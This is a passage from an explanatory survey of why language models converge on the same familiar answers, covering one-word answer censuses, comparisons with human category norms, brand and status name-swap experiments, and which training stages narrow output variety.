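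The exceptions are also large. Claude models became steadily more conventional up to Opus 4.5, but then some of the fifth generation became less conventional again, while others, such as Sonnet 5 at 1.19, stayed low. Leaving Claude out makes the downward trend clear, but Parikh chose to do so after seeing the data and labels the choice exploratory. The results suggest that GPT, Gemini, Grok and Qwen have become more conventional, but that this isn't a general rule.

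### How far the rankings can be trusted

Each score depends on the other models in the census, so a different selection of models could have produced a different ranking. Parikh tested how stable the ranking was. Removing a model's relatives from the pool left the ranking almost unchanged, with a correlation of 0.993, although GPT-5.6 Sol rose from 25th to 17th because its many siblings were no longer in the pool. In 200 trials with one random model per family in the pool, Phi-4, Hermes 4 70B and DeepSeek V3.2 always took the top three places and Opus 4.5 always came last. Rankings from two random halves of the categories had a typical correlation of 0.87.

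The answers were also stable over time. Parikh compared 41 models' replies from July 2026 with their replies from September and October. The pooled answers from the two periods differed about as much as two random halves of the same data do, and the most common answer changed in only two of 31 categories.

Most of these checks reuse answers from the same kind of one-word request, so they can't show whether a different request would produce the same ranking. When Parikh dropped the one-word instruction, the leading answers stayed mostly the same except in categories of names, but the new ranking of models correlated with the old one at only 0.58. A tester can therefore rely on the finding that models converge on oak, and on large differences like the one between Phi-4 and Opus 4.5. Neighbouring ranks mean little because their 90% intervals can overlap, as do those for Opus 4.5 (0.86 to 1.15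 bits) and Opus 4.7, which ranks just above it (0.96 to 1.28 bits).

### The comparison with people

Since the 1950s, psychologists have measured which members of a category come to mind by asking participants to name as many as they can in a set time. The resulting category-production norms report how many people named each item and how many named it first. In *Category production norms for 117 concrete and abstract categories*, Banks and Connell (2022) gave 60 people at a British university one minute per category to name items aloud, with 20 people for each category.

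Parikh used a larger American set of norms that Van Overschelde, Rawson and Dunlosky published in 2004, with more than 600 participants per category. According to *Category Exemplar Production Norms for Hong Kong Cantonese*, the "first" share in those norms is the number of participants who named the item first, divided by the number who gave any response. This measure counts one answer per person, so it can be compared with the models' one-word replies.

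| Measure | Models | US students |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of the leading answer, 20 categories | 69% | 36% |
| Average number of answers with more than 5% each, 20 categories | 2.8 | 4.8 |
| Share of the leading answer with one vote per model, 14 categories | 75% | 34% |
| Effective number of answers with one vote per model, 14 categories | 2.2 | 8.9 |

The models' answers were more concentrated than the students' in 18 of the 20 categories. The exceptions were occupations, where the two groups were practically tied, and countries, where the students overwhelmingly named their own. The models also rarely gave some of the students' common alternatives. Orange was the first fruit named by 14% of students but appeared in only 3 of 828 model answers.

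For the last two rows, Parikh counted each model's most frequent answer as its single vote and used the 14 categories for which he had the complete human distribution. He doesn't name the formula for the effective number, but it is probably the one based on entropy, because the version based on summed squared shares could not exceed 8.7 with a leading share of 34%.

This voting method somewhat exaggerates the contrast. A student's first response is one draw from the answers that student might have given, whereas a model's most frequent answer leaves out any variation in its replies. Taking one random reply per model would be a closer match, and on average it would reproduce the shares in the pooled data. The 69% is therefore the better figure to quote, even though the 75% looks more like a vote among individuals.

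Of the models' votes, 92% went to answers that at least one student had also given, but the models and students shared a leading answer in only 5 of the 14 categories. So the models often converge on a less popular human answer rather than simply exaggerating the most popular one.

The students were starting a list, while the models had to choose a single word. This difference could push the result either way, because someone starting a list may write whatever comes first, and someone giving only one answer may stop to pick a good example. Categories with an obvious example are also overrepresented among the 20 shared ones. The models' leading answer averages 69% in the shared categories, compared with a median of 58% across the whole census.

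The age and nationality of the students matter more in some categories than in others. Banks and Connell note that the top four dances among Americans changed from waltz, frug, twist and foxtrot in 1969 to ballet, tango, salsa and hip hop in 2004, while the top four colours stayed the same. *Updated Australian category norms for neuropsychological and cognitive testing* (Zheng, Brady and colleagues, 2026) compared 1,011 Australian adults with the British sample and found similar differences between countries. The rank correlation of how often people named each item was 0.92 for precious stones but 0.43 for birds. The figure for birds may understate the difference because it includes only birds on both lists. The blue tit, the second most frequently named bird in the British norms, is not on the Australian list.

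A tester who wants to know whether models favour the same dance or bird as people should therefore use recent norms from the relevant country. Changing fashions don't explain the overall difference in concentration as easily, because they can replace the most common answer without doubling its share. Parikh also expects answers from a broader population to vary more than students' answers, which would widen the gap between models and people. The Australian sample could test this, since its participants were aged 18 to 85. Researchers collected their answers in March 2022, before ChatGPT could have influenced them.

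### Longer answers and the Artificial Hivemind

One-word answers are easy to count, but people mostly ask chatbots for sentences and paragraphs. To study these longer answers, Jiang and colleagues extracted about 26,000 open-ended requests from a public collection of real users' chatbot conversations and picked 100 for close study. They tested more than 70 models and reported 25 in detail.

Average similarity was high both within a single model, where it mostly exceeded 0.8, and between models. Some replies overlapped word for word. For example, two Qwen models produced the same nine words, beginning "Empower Your Journey", when asked for a motto for a social media page about success and wealth.

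The paper's best-known example is a request for a metaphor about time. Jiang and colleagues reduced the embeddings of 1,250 replies to two dimensions and plotted them. They saw two clusters, a large one around the idea of time as a river and a smaller one around time as a weaver.

Schaeffer and colleagues repeated the test with 15 newer models and found that the two-dimensional plot was misleading. Its dimensions captured only 25% to 41% of the variation in the embeddings, depending on the topic and the embedding model, so the plot could hide many smaller groups. The researchers then had Claude Fable 5 read each reply and record what the reply compared time to.

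| Time compared to | Share of 750 replies |
|---|---|
| A river | 80.5% |
| A sculptor | 18.4% |
| A pickpocket | 16.4% |
| A weaver | 13.6% |
| Fire | 6.0% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because 132 replies offered several metaphors to choose from. Besides these five metaphors, the replies included 32 less common ones, such as a glacier, a candle and a calligrapher. Of 2,150 replies from the original study, 90.2% used the river and 3.3% used weaving.

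This re-analysis finds one dominant idea instead of two rival ones, so the answers are still concentrated, arguably more than they first appeared. Much of the tail comes from five models that often give several metaphors in one reply. Among the 617 replies that gave only one, the river's share rises to 85.1% and the effective number of metaphors, calculated from entropy, falls from 6.23 to 1.86.

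Time was also a favourable example. Schaeffer and colleagues tested eleven other topics, including love, travel and food, and found that a single model's replies were more alike for time than for any of the others.

### How similar different ideas look

The original study's baseline is a more serious problem than its choice of example, because it affects all 100 requests. The baseline is the similarity between replies to unrelated requests, which is only 0.1 to 0.2. Any two sensible replies to the same request will be more similar than that.

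Schaeffer and colleagues built a stricter baseline from pairs of replies that answer the same request with different ideas, such as one comparing time to a river and another comparing it to a thief. To find these pairs, they had a language model label the main idea of each reply for 15 requests. For 50 requests, they used an algorithm to group the replies by their embeddings, then paired replies from different groups.

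| Pairs of replies | Typical similarity | Pairs above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Different requests | 0.11 | Under 0.1% |
| Same request, different ideas by label | 0.70 | 20% |
| Same request, different ideas by grouping | 0.72 | 32% |
| Same request, all pairs in the original study | – | 61.2% |

A similarity of 0.8 is therefore weak evidence that two replies share an idea. The original study's pairs still pass 0.8 about two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas. The 61.2% comes from a run that used a sampling method meant to increase variety, and the figure for ordinary sampling is at least as high.

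The remaining excess shows that models repeat ideas, as the river example already did, but not that they repeat them more than people do. Some pairs of human replies would also share an idea, and those pairs would raise the total above a baseline made only of different ideas. People have used the river as a metaphor for time since Heraclitus, as Schaeffer and colleagues point out, so models that overuse it could be copying people faithfully.

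Jiang and colleagues also took the 50 most similar replies to each request and counted how many of the 25 models had written them. The average was about eight. They noted that the count would be one if every model wrote in its own distinct way. Schaeffer and colleagues calculated that it would be about 22 if the models were indistinguishable. It is hard to say whether eight is high without knowing what the count would be for 25 people.

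### What a fair human baseline requires

People and models should be compared on the same requests. For *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind*, Davey, Adelöw and colleagues (2026) took 390 requests in 13 languages from a public dataset in which volunteers had written at least three answers to each. They then collected 50 replies per request from each of 23 open-weight models, and used the same embedding model as Jiang and colleagues.

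| Two answers to the same request | Average similarity |
|---|---|
| From the same model | 0.857 |
| From two different models | 0.750 |
| From two different people | 0.657 |

The sources of the answers also have to match. Fifty replies from one model are like fifty answers from one person, who would surely repeat themselves too. A fair comparison sets different people against different models, which cuts the gap from 0.200 to 0.093. Davey and colleagues defend the larger figure because many users consult the same model but hear from many different people. That is a good reason to use it when the concern is what a population reads, but it is weak evidence that a model has fewer ideas than a person.

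Answers also need to be of similar length, but the models' averaged 2,337 characters and people's averaged 585. Davey and colleagues cut every answer to 500 characters and found that the gap between a single model and people barely changed. This helps, but it compares the opening of a typical model's answer with a nearly complete human one. They also did not use the shortened answers to repeat the fairer comparison between different models and different people. Asking both groups for two sentences would avoid the problem.

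Davey and colleagues found that the smallest models looked diverse in Japanese and Basque because their replies were incoherent. Basque was the only language in which people's answers were more alike than answers from different models, and weak models may have contributed to that result.

The human baseline must also contain only answers that people wrote themselves. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect their own baseline from paid online workers but discarded it because they suspected that language models had written most of the submissions. Such answers would make the human sample more like the models' and so bias the comparison towards finding no difference. In *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026), a study of survey respondents who use chatbots, model-written answers to a question about drones and privacy had an average similarity of 0.535, compared with 0.347 for human-written ones.

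Dong and Yakura (2026), in *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate*, took more precautions. They asked people to complete metaphors about experiences such as sitting through their most boring class. The survey warned participants in the no-AI group the first time they switched to another window and ended their session the second time, which happened to 24 people. This catches someone who opens a chatbot on the same computer, but not someone who uses one on a phone.

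The researchers then gave three models the same tasks and a description of each participant's age, education, first language and other characteristics. The best model's metaphors had 75.3% of the diversity of those from people working without AI. The descriptions should have made the models' answers more varied, since every prompt was different. But the tasks asked for memories, and people who have attended different classes have an advantage over a model that has to invent one. The gap may not be the same size for requests to name a tree or a composer.

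Finally, a similarity score should match people's judgments of which answers are the same. Schaeffer and colleagues recommend having people judge pairs of replies and checking which automatic measure agrees with them, instead of adopting a threshold such as 0.8 by convention. A tester can skip this step for requests with short answers. Asking several hundred people to "Name a tree. Reply with one word only", once each and under supervision, would remove the main procedural difference between the census and the student norms, and would cost little.

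## Testing whether fame itself decides the choice

A model may name a famous sunscreen because it is famous or because it is good. Popularity scores can't separate these explanations, because they only show that answers lean towards well-known items. A controlled experiment can separate them better. The tester gives the model several products with identical descriptions, changes only the names, and checks whether the choice follows the name. Economists have long studied hiring this way, by sending employers identical CVs under different names.

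### How a name-swap test works

The test compares a real brand with names the model has never seen. An invented name may belong to a real company, so it has to be checked. In *Incumbent Advantage*, Chu and Hou (2026) had GPT-4o-mini write 30 candidate names for each type of skincare product and dropped any with more than 100 Google results. They then asked the models in their study about the remaining names and removed those for which the models showed specific product knowledge. This last step needs care, since a model can guess from the name that "HydraSync Therapy" moisturises skin. *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026) counts a name as recognised only if the model gives a specific fact that nobody could guess.

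The description can also give the brand away. In a name-swap test on real product pages, Monaco and colleagues replaced every brand name, product name and web address with a placeholder. Models still identified the brand correctly 38% of the time, though their accuracy was unrelated to the size of the brand's advantage.

Models also favour certain positions in a list, so each product should appear equally often in every position. Monaco and colleagues did this with ten orders of five pages. Choices vary between runs of the same prompt, so the tester should run some prompts twice unchanged to measure how often this happens. Only changes beyond that rate are due to the name.

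Giving a famous product and an unknown one identical descriptions shows whether the name alone affects the model's choice. To measure how much, the tester raises the unknown product's rating or lowers its price in small steps until the model chooses it half the time. The extra stars or discount needed is the value of the famous name.

### A brand that won every trial

Chu and Hou gave GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash lists of ten skincare products, one real and nine invented. All ten had the same price and ingredients, and a rating of 4.5 stars from 5,000 reviews. The real products were a moisturiser and a cleanser from CeraVe, an exfoliant from Paula's Choice and a sunscreen from EltaMD. The models chose the real product in all 670 valid trials. With no preference, they would have chosen it in about 67. Smaller tests with Anker cables and Duracell batteries gave the same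 result.

The preference for the real product mostly disappeared when the invented one was better. When the models chose between one real and one invented product, they picked the real one only 3% of the time if its specifications were clearly worse. Chu and Hou then varied one feature at a time. The invented product won 6% of trials when ratings were equal and 64% when it had the smallest rating advantage tested, which their figures imply was 0.1 stars. Linear interpolation between these two results puts the 50% point at an advantage of 0.075 stars, a value they did not test directly. By the same method, a 7.3% lower price or 1.6 times as many reviews would also have brought the invented product to 50%.

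The results differed widely between models. At the smallest rating advantage, GPT-4o-mini chose the invented product in 92% of trials, Gemini in 83% and Claude in 22%. Claude's figure levelled off at 42.5%, so it chose the invented product less than half the time at every rating advantage tested. The 0.075-star figure therefore combines two models that usually switch for a very small rating advantage with one that usually doesn't switch.

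In another experiment, the models ranked ten products with high, medium or low specifications. The table shows the average rank, where 1 is best.

| Specifications | Real brand | Invented brand |
|---|---|---|
| High | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Medium | 1.50 | 5.62 |
| Low | 9.61 | 9.98 |

Specifications explained 82.4% of the variance in rank, list position 6.5% and brand only 1.2%. This is consistent with the 670 trials because brand's share of the variance depends on what else the experimenter varies. The name is almost the only thing that can affect the choice when specifications are identical, but quality explains most of the differences in rank when some products are excellent and others poor. The 1.2% also covers all three quality levels, and the real name still raised a product about four places at medium quality but made almost no difference at the extremes.

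Chu and Hou conclude that brand is a tiebreaker. Its practical importance then depends on how often products are nearly tied. Chu and Hou chose skincare partly because products of the same type have nearly identical active ingredients. Near ties may therefore be common in skincare, and brand could decide many recommendations and keep small firms out of them.

### When every rival makes the same claim

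If fame breaks ties, any apparent difference in quality should weaken its effect. Chu and Hou tested this by keeping the specifications identical and adding a sales pitch to the invented product. When the pitch mentioned dermatologists and a fictitious peer-reviewed clinical trial, the model chose the invented product 73% of the time. This pitch had the same effect as an extra 0.17 stars. A warning that the product often sells out raised its share from a baseline of about 4% to only 12%. Monaco and colleagues rewrote pages without adding any facts, which moved a page by only about 0.02 places in a ranking of five. New claims seem to matter much more than polished wording.

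One result doesn't fit the idea that fame only breaks ties. In lists of ten, the real brand's share fell from 100% to 20% when one of the nine rivals had the clinical claim. It recovered to 55% with three such rivals, 75% with six and 94% when all nine had it. Chu and Hou explain the recovery by arguing that a claim made by everyone no longer sets anyone apart. But the real product never had the claim, so all nine rivals still had an apparent advantage over it, and one of them should have won if fame only broke ties. The models may have discounted nine copies of the same sentence as advertising, or returned to the familiar name because the nine rivals were tied with one another.

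### Fame or distrust of unknown names

Chu and Hou reject another possible explanation for the 670 wins, that models avoid names they have never seen. First, if models strongly distrusted unknown names, an invented brand should need a large quality advantage to win, but a small one was enough. Second, a general distrust of unknown names should protect every famous brand equally, but at the smallest rating advantage, the invented rivals won 43% of trials against Anker and 67% against Duracell.

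Neither argument rules out mild distrust of unknown names. If a model penalized an unknown name by the equivalent of 0.075 stars, the results would look the same. Anker and Duracell also sell different products, and a small difference in ratings may matter more for batteries than for cables.

A better test compares real brands that differ in fame. If a model can identify both, neither should rank lower for being unknown. Monaco and colleagues ran this test with 24 shopping questions and four models. The models ranked five product pages, one of which appeared under different names.

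| Names compared on the same page | Places gained by the first |
|---|---|
| True brand and product, against invented ones | 0.44 |
| Less-known real brand, against invented brand | 0.19 |
| Better-known real brand, against less-known one | 0.05, not significant |

In the second and third comparisons, both versions of the page used the same invented product name. Having a real brand name made a clear difference, but having a better-known one did not, even though the better-known brand was at least four times as popular, measured by Google searches. This supports the distrust explanation, or at least the idea that extra fame adds little once a model recognizes the brand. However, 24 questions may be too few to detect a small effect, and none of the less-known brands was truly obscure, because models had mentioned them in answer to the same questions.

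People show a similar pattern. *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* (2018) describes the recognition heuristic: if you recognise only one of two things, you assume it scores higher on whatever you are judging. For example, Westerners tend to say that Hong Kong is larger than Chongqing, although Chongqing has about four times as many inhabitants. *A review of possible effects of cognitive biases* (2018) summarises research in which a median of 93% of judgments followed this rule. The rule doesn't apply when someone recognises both options, which fits the small difference between the two real brands.

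Models may also favour well-known brands because of their reputation rather than their fame. Chu and Hou acknowledge that a brand name brings with it everything the model learned about the brand, including endorsements and customers' opinions. If two products both have 4.5 stars, it is reasonable to prefer the one whose maker has a good record. To separate fame from reputation, a tester would need to compare well-known brands that have poor reputations with little-known brands that have excellent ones. Neither study did this, so their results show that recognised names help, but not that fame alone is the reason.

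### Status labels on academic papers

The same method can test the effect of status signals. In *Authority Bias in Conversational Search Engines for Academic Paper Recommendation*, Jinadu, Ghazvinian and colleagues (2026) asked eight models to recommend one of ten computer science papers for each of 250 research questions. They kept the titles and abstracts fixed but swapped the venues, citation counts and author details between high-status and low-status papers. The recommendation changed in 39.2% of cases.

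Jinadu and colleagues treat every change as evidence of bias, but some would probably have happened anyway. They ran each prompt once, at default settings, and did not measure how often the same prompt gives different answers. If a model recommended five papers with probabilities of 60%, 20%, 10%, 5% and 5%, two identical runs would disagree 58.5% of the time. In a second condition, where the researchers only inflated the status of middle-ranking papers, 21.7% of recommendations changed. If random variation was similar in both conditions, it can explain at most about 22 of the 39 percentage points.

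Only 40.9% of the changes after the swap led to a paper with a higher status score, which is puzzling at first. The average shares are more informative than the direction of the changes, because random variation should leave them roughly unchanged. Papers in the top status tier received 52.1% of recommendations with their own labels and 32.5% after the swap, close to their 30% share of the lists. The bottom tier's share of recommendations rose from 11.8% to 20.2%. Much of the top tier's advantage therefore came from the labels.

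Inflating a paper's status had much less effect. Models chose the inflated papers 27.1% of the time, compared with 25.6% expected by chance, and four of the eight models chose them slightly less often than chance. A pilot with three small models also suggests that status doesn't always decide the choice, even when papers have the same title and abstract. The status signals only weakly predicted which of the ten identical papers the models chose. The venue was the best predictor, and the authors' institutions had almost no effect.

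A model's stated reasons for a recommendation are a poor substitute for this kind of test. When the prompt told models to ignore prestige and judge only the abstract, the share of explanations that mentioned status fell from 31.6% to 7.6%, while the share of recommendations that changed after the swap fell less, from 44.2% to 31.4%. Jinadu and colleagues infer that the instruction reduces mentions of status more than it reduces the influence of status. They may be right, but an unknown part of the remaining 31.4% is random variation, so the instruction may have worked better than it appears.

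### Famous wrong answers

Abdallah and colleagues tested whether fame can draw models away from a correct answer. They took 12,210 factual questions and wrote several versions of three wrong options for each. In the "popular trap" version, every wrong option had more Wikipedia page views than the right answer. Across 22 open models and four sets of questions, models chose popular wrong answers 53.6% of the time on average, and the rank correlation between being correct and the popularity of the chosen option averaged −0.88. They also report that models chose popular wrong answers 66% of the time, with a correlation of −0.89, but those figures come from one model, DeepSeek-V2-Lite, on one set of questions.

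Most of that correlation probably follows from how the researchers built the options. Every wrong option in the trap is more popular than the right answer, so every mistake counts as choosing something popular. A model that guessed at random would pick a more popular wrong answer 75% of the time. Suppose all the right answers have lower popularity scores than all the wrong answers, with no ties. The rank correlation for a model that gets a fraction *p* of the questions right is then −√(3*p*(1 − *p*)), whatever the reason for its mistakes. At the average accuracy of 43.8%, this gives −0.86, almost the same as the reported average.

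The study's check on questions that models could answer without seeing any options has the same problem. When five models got those questions wrong in the trap, they chose a more popular option 99.8% of the time, but the design makes almost any other result impossible.

Accuracy is a better test, because a pull towards fame should make models do worse when the wrong options are famous.

| Accuracy | Random wrong options | More popular wrong options | Less popular wrong options |
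|---|---|---|---|
| 22 open models, average | 42.5% | 43.8% | 43.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 65.1% | 58.7% | 67.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 62.8% | 55.4% | 64.6% |

On average, the open models did no worse in the trap. Abdallah and colleagues suggest that some famous options are easy to rule out because they have little to do with the question, and this could hide a bias towards famous options. The last column is less reliable because the researchers used random options when they couldn't find enough unpopular ones. The two larger models lost six to seven points in the trap, which is better evidence that famous options can mislead, but those results come from only one set of 874 questions.

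Another version of the test avoids the problem with the correlation. The right answer was "None of the above", and the wrong options were one famous name and two obscure ones. Models chose the famous name 34% of the time and the right answer 11%, which leaves an average of about 27.5% for each obscure name. This suggests a modest tendency to choose the famous name over an obscure one, and a much stronger tendency to choose any name over "None of the above".

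### Preferring what is already in place

A preference for the status quo can look like a preference for fame. The University of Waterloo's *AI chatbots hesitant to recommend change* (2026) describes a study of climate-related advice that tested 11 models with nearly 55,000 prompts. Asked whether to proceed with a policy, the models answered yes 70% of the time if it was already in place and 34% of the time if it was new. ScholarPeer's *Chatbots Lean Toward the Status Quo* (2026) reports that these policy figures come from six chatbots and that both versions of the question described the same trade-off. Advice about recipes and home heating showed no clear bias.

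Fame can't explain a gap between two versions of a trade-off that differ only in whether the policy has already been adopted, because the policy is equally well known in both. A carbon tax is well known even in countries that don't have one, while an obscure local parking rule may have been in force for decades. A model biased towards fame should favour the tax, and one biased towards the status quo should favour the parking rule. A request such as "Name a composer" involves no status quo.

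Part of the gap may also be sensible, since changing a policy has costs and an existing policy has already been tried. But models seem to favour inaction in other settings too. In the moral dilemmas described in PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*, they endorsed inaction more often than people did, even when acting might have helped more people.

The study also found that models recommended electric cars more often to users in Norway than to users in Canada, but in both countries less often than people buy them. This could be a preference for the status quo, but petrol cars may also be better known, and the comparison with sales can't separate the two explanations. A tester could separate them by describing a famous and an obscure option to the model and varying which one the user already has.

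### Choosing from a list and recalling an example

All of these experiments show the model its options, so the tester can hold the descriptions constant and attribute a change in the choice to the name or label. When someone asks for an example without giving a list, the model has to produce the candidates itself, and an item can go unchosen because the model never produces it as a candidate.

Chu and Hou's data show that how often a model picks a brand from a list can differ greatly from how often it names that brand without one. When they asked for the five best sunscreen brands in Chinese, EltaMD appeared in between 0% and 20% of the answers, depending on the model. When they put EltaMD on a Chinese list with nine invented brands, the models chose it every time. The list results would have greatly overstated how often a Chinese user hears about EltaMD. In another test, a search program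 passed the model only the five products whose descriptions best matched the request. When all the descriptions were neutral, the real brand was never among those five, so its share of recommendations fell from 100% to zero.

*Evaluating Brand Retrieval and Ranking in Large Language Model Recommendations* (2026) reports that six models often left out large, established brands when the prompt named only a product category. More specific questions showed that a model could know a brand yet rarely recommend it, and describing the shopper's needs could bring a missing brand into the answer. The link between fame and recommendations varied widely between categories.

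The tiebreaker idea could still explain why fame might matter in recall. "Name a tree" gives no criterion for preferring one tree to another, so the model could pick a familiar one. But this is an extrapolation, because a model that answers "oak" may never have compared it with hornbeam.

A tester can use both kinds of request to distinguish poor recall from a bias in choosing. Suppose a model never mentions Louise Farrenc when asked for a nineteenth-century composer of symphonies, but often picks her from a list that includes Mendelssohn and Schumann. Then the problem is mainly recall, and a more detailed request may bring her up. If the model also rejects her on the list, even when all three composers are described equally favourably, then it also favours the better-known names when it chooses.

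## Finding the cause in training

There are four plausible explanations for why models repeat the same familiar answers, and each predicts a different test result.

| Possible cause | Test | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| The model doesn't know other items | Ask for a long list or for the whole distribution | The model can't supply them |
| The model copies word frequencies in its training text | Compare its answers with those frequencies | The most frequent word wins, with a share close to its frequency |
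| Imitating example replies narrows the answers | Compare the model before and after supervised fine-tuning | The answers narrow sharply at that stage |
| Training on approval rewards familiar answers | Test what raters prefer, and compare the model before and after preference training | Raters favour the familiar, and the answers narrow at that stage |

More than one of these can be true. For example, a model could pick up a mild preference for oak from its training text, and later training could make that preference much stronger.

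### Whether models know other items

Lack of knowledge is the easiest explanation to test, because the tester can ask the model for more examples. Jang and colleagues found that GPT-4o can describe a target distribution accurately but doesn't follow it when asked for one answer per call. They tried warning the model about its bias, showing it demonstrations and telling it to reason step by step, but at best the average error fell only from 0.52 to 0.43.

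Since the prompt stated the target, the model could describe it just by repeating the numbers. A simpler test doesn't have this problem. GPT-4o's knowledge certainly covers every whole number from 1 to 100, but when Jang and colleagues asked it for a random one, it answered 42 in 78% of calls. When they told it not to pick 42, it picked 37 in 52% of calls.

Zhang and colleagues found something similar with US states. When they asked for a single state, models kept answering California and Texas. When they asked Claude Sonnet 4 for states with probabilities, the probabilities, averaged over ten trials, were close to how often each state's name occurs in RedPajama, an open collection of training text. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two distributions, which is zero when they are identical, was only 0.12. So the model had learned about the other states and roughly how often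 each is mentioned.

Lack of knowledge is easy to rule out as the cause when models are asked for a US state, because there are only 50 and any large model's training data covers all of them. It also can't explain why models that can name maple and pine nearly always answer oak when asked for a tree. It probably limits how many obscure composers a model can name.

### Whether models copy word frequencies

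If models copied word frequencies, the modal answer would usually be the most common word in its category. Parikh checked this by looking up the census answers in a frequency list compiled from several large collections of text. In only 14 of 96 categories, the modal answer was more common in text than every other answer the models gave. For example, *potato* is about three times as common as *carrot* in ordinary text, but of the 828 answers for vegetables, 92% were *carrot* and only 4 answers were *potato*.

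Word frequency also doesn't explain why the modal answers are so dominant. If models had drawn from the same set of answers in proportion to word frequency, the modal answer would have averaged 12% of replies, not the observed 63%. Modal answers that are common words did not take a noticeably larger share of replies than rarer ones (a correlation of 0.08).

Frequency still has some influence. Within a category, more common words tended to appear as answers more often, with an average rank correlation of 0.30. This fits what Mozafari and colleagues found, that models' judgments of popularity roughly follow counts in training text.

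Parikh argues that the test favors the frequency explanation, partly because the list counts every meaning of a word. This helps the explanation when the modal answer has several meanings, as *rose* does, but hurts it when a rival answer has several. If even one model answered *plane* or *ash* when asked for a tree, all the text about aircraft or volcanoes would count against *oak*.

The test also uses general word counts, but a model learns which words tend to follow others. Writers who need an example of a tree may choose oak far more often than its overall frequency suggests. To test this, researchers could search an open training corpus for phrases like "trees such as" and count what follows. The results so far rule out the idea that models simply copy word counts, but the preference could still come from the training text.

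### What supervised fine-tuning adds

Some developers publish a copy of their model, called a checkpoint, after each stage of training, so researchers can see when answers converge. Parikh sent each of the 96 census requests to such checkpoints 20 times and counted how often they gave the census's modal answer.

| Model | Base | After SFT | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
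| OLMo 3.1 32B | 23% | 54% | 58% | 57% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 25% | 37% | 43% | 42% |
| Tülu 3 8B | 5% | 22% | 19% | 18% |

The largest change came during SFT in all three models. In OLMo 3.1 32B, the average entropy of the answers also fell at this stage, from 3.19 bits to 1.35, which is equivalent to going from about nine equally common answers to about two and a half.

But base models only continue text, so some of their replies aren't answers, and part of the jump comes from the model learning to answer. Parikh therefore compared the probabilities that each checkpoint assigned to the most common census answers, about six per category. The base models already ranked the modal answer first in 56% to 68% of categories, against 17% by chance. In OLMo 3.1 32B, the figure was 68% both before and after SFT.

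SFT made this model's favourites somewhat more dominant. The most common answer's share of the probability assigned to those six or so candidates rose from 44% to 58%. Its share of the sampled answers rose far more, from 23% to 54%, so much of that increase probably came from the model learning to give one of the usual answers at all.

In *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, Fortier, Chen and West (2026) tested the role of SFT by controlling the training examples. They trained the base version of Llama 3.1 8B on 950 general examples and 30 metaphors, then asked it for 100 metaphors each about time, nostalgia, doubt, language and hope. The model had a favourite image for every topic except hope, although the training metaphors covered none of these topics and used none of the favoured images.

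They then added one metaphor per topic to the training examples. When the new metaphor used the model's most common image, that image rose to between 48% and 92% of answers, whereas the sixth most common image reached only 1% to 12% when it was added instead. The model did not pick up implausible food images, such as time as a sandwich, and kept comparing time to a river.

SFT can introduce a preference as well as amplify one. Fortier and colleagues conclude that it can only amplify one, but the model in their experiment learned an implausible image for time once the training set contained five to seven copies of the metaphor. Real SFT datasets can contain millions of examples, so popular answers could easily occur more often than that, although a few copies may have less effect in a much larger dataset.

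SFT may have introduced *serendipity* as an answer. When Parikh asked OLMo 3.1 32B to pick a word, the base model never answered *serendipity* in 199 runs, but after SFT it was the top answer, at 14%. The base model may still have given it a small probability, since 199 runs can only rule out values above about 1.5%. The word occurs in only 395 of the 2.15 million SFT examples. In the examples that teach the model to use software tools, an imaginary random-word tool returns *serendipity* more often than any other word. Those examples may have taught the model this answer, but nobody has retrained it without them to check.

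Training a model to imitate people doesn't have to make its answers less varied. In *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026) trained four chat models on people's responses to three large surveys. Before this training, for three of the models, two answers from the same model matched 1.6 to 2.9 times as often as answers from two people. With enough human examples, the ratio came close to 1 for all four.

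They also prove that a model that imitates people closely enough must give matching answers about as often as people do. The two probabilities can differ by at most the square root of the KL divergence from the human distribution to the model's. If that divergence is 0.01, for example, they differ by at most 0.1. So when SFT makes a model's answers narrower than people's, the examples were probably too few or didn't reflect the full range of human answers.

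### Why studies disagree about the stage

*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* shows the effect of the training examples by comparing three versions of OLMo 3 7B built from the same base model. In SFT, the Think version learned from 2.3 million worked solutions written by two other models, while the Instruct version learned from 2.2 million replies from a wider range of sources, including several GPT models. The RL-Zero version skipped SFT and preference training and went straight to reinforcement learning. The table shows changes in the average embedding distance between replies over 15 tasks, as a percentage of the base model's.

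| Version | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | Skipped | Skipped | −7 | 93% |

Almost all of Think's loss of variety happened during SFT, while Instruct also lost a substantial amount during DPO. The researchers conclude that the stage at which variety disappears depends on the training data. The comparison is imperfect because Instruct started from the Think model after SFT, not the base model. From that starting point, Instruct's own SFT restored variety, typically about 40% of what Think had lost. Skobelev and colleagues likewise found that SFT can increase the variety of a model's answers as well as reduce it.

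Some of the lost variety consisted of mistakes. When the researchers compared only correct answers, 38% of the drop remained on one set of programming problems and 83% on a test of following instructions. If a base model sometimes names a flower when asked for a tree, training that stops this makes its answers less varied but better.

The training stage responsible also depends on the task. Zhang and colleagues found that the diversity of poems by the 70B version of Tülu 3 fell from 45.4% in the base model to 20.8% after SFT, and DPO then roughly halved it to 10.8%. In Parikh's test of the 8B version, by contrast, one-word answers became slightly less conventional after DPO. The difference in model size may matter, but a poem also involves hundreds of word choices, each of which preference training can affect.

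Jang and colleagues measured how badly OLMo 2 failed to follow a stated distribution. The error rose from 0.24 in the base model to 0.32 after SFT, 0.41 after DPO and 0.44 after reinforcement learning, so DPO added about as much as SFT. A large increase can also occur without preference training. The error rose from 0.20 to 0.45 in Mistral 7B, whose developers describe SFT but no reinforcement learning from human feedback. Extra training in general doesn't explain the increase, because a version of Qwen 2.5 with trillions of additional tokens of ordinary pretraining had an error of 0.17, slightly below the base model's 0.20. The assistant version had an error of 0.54.

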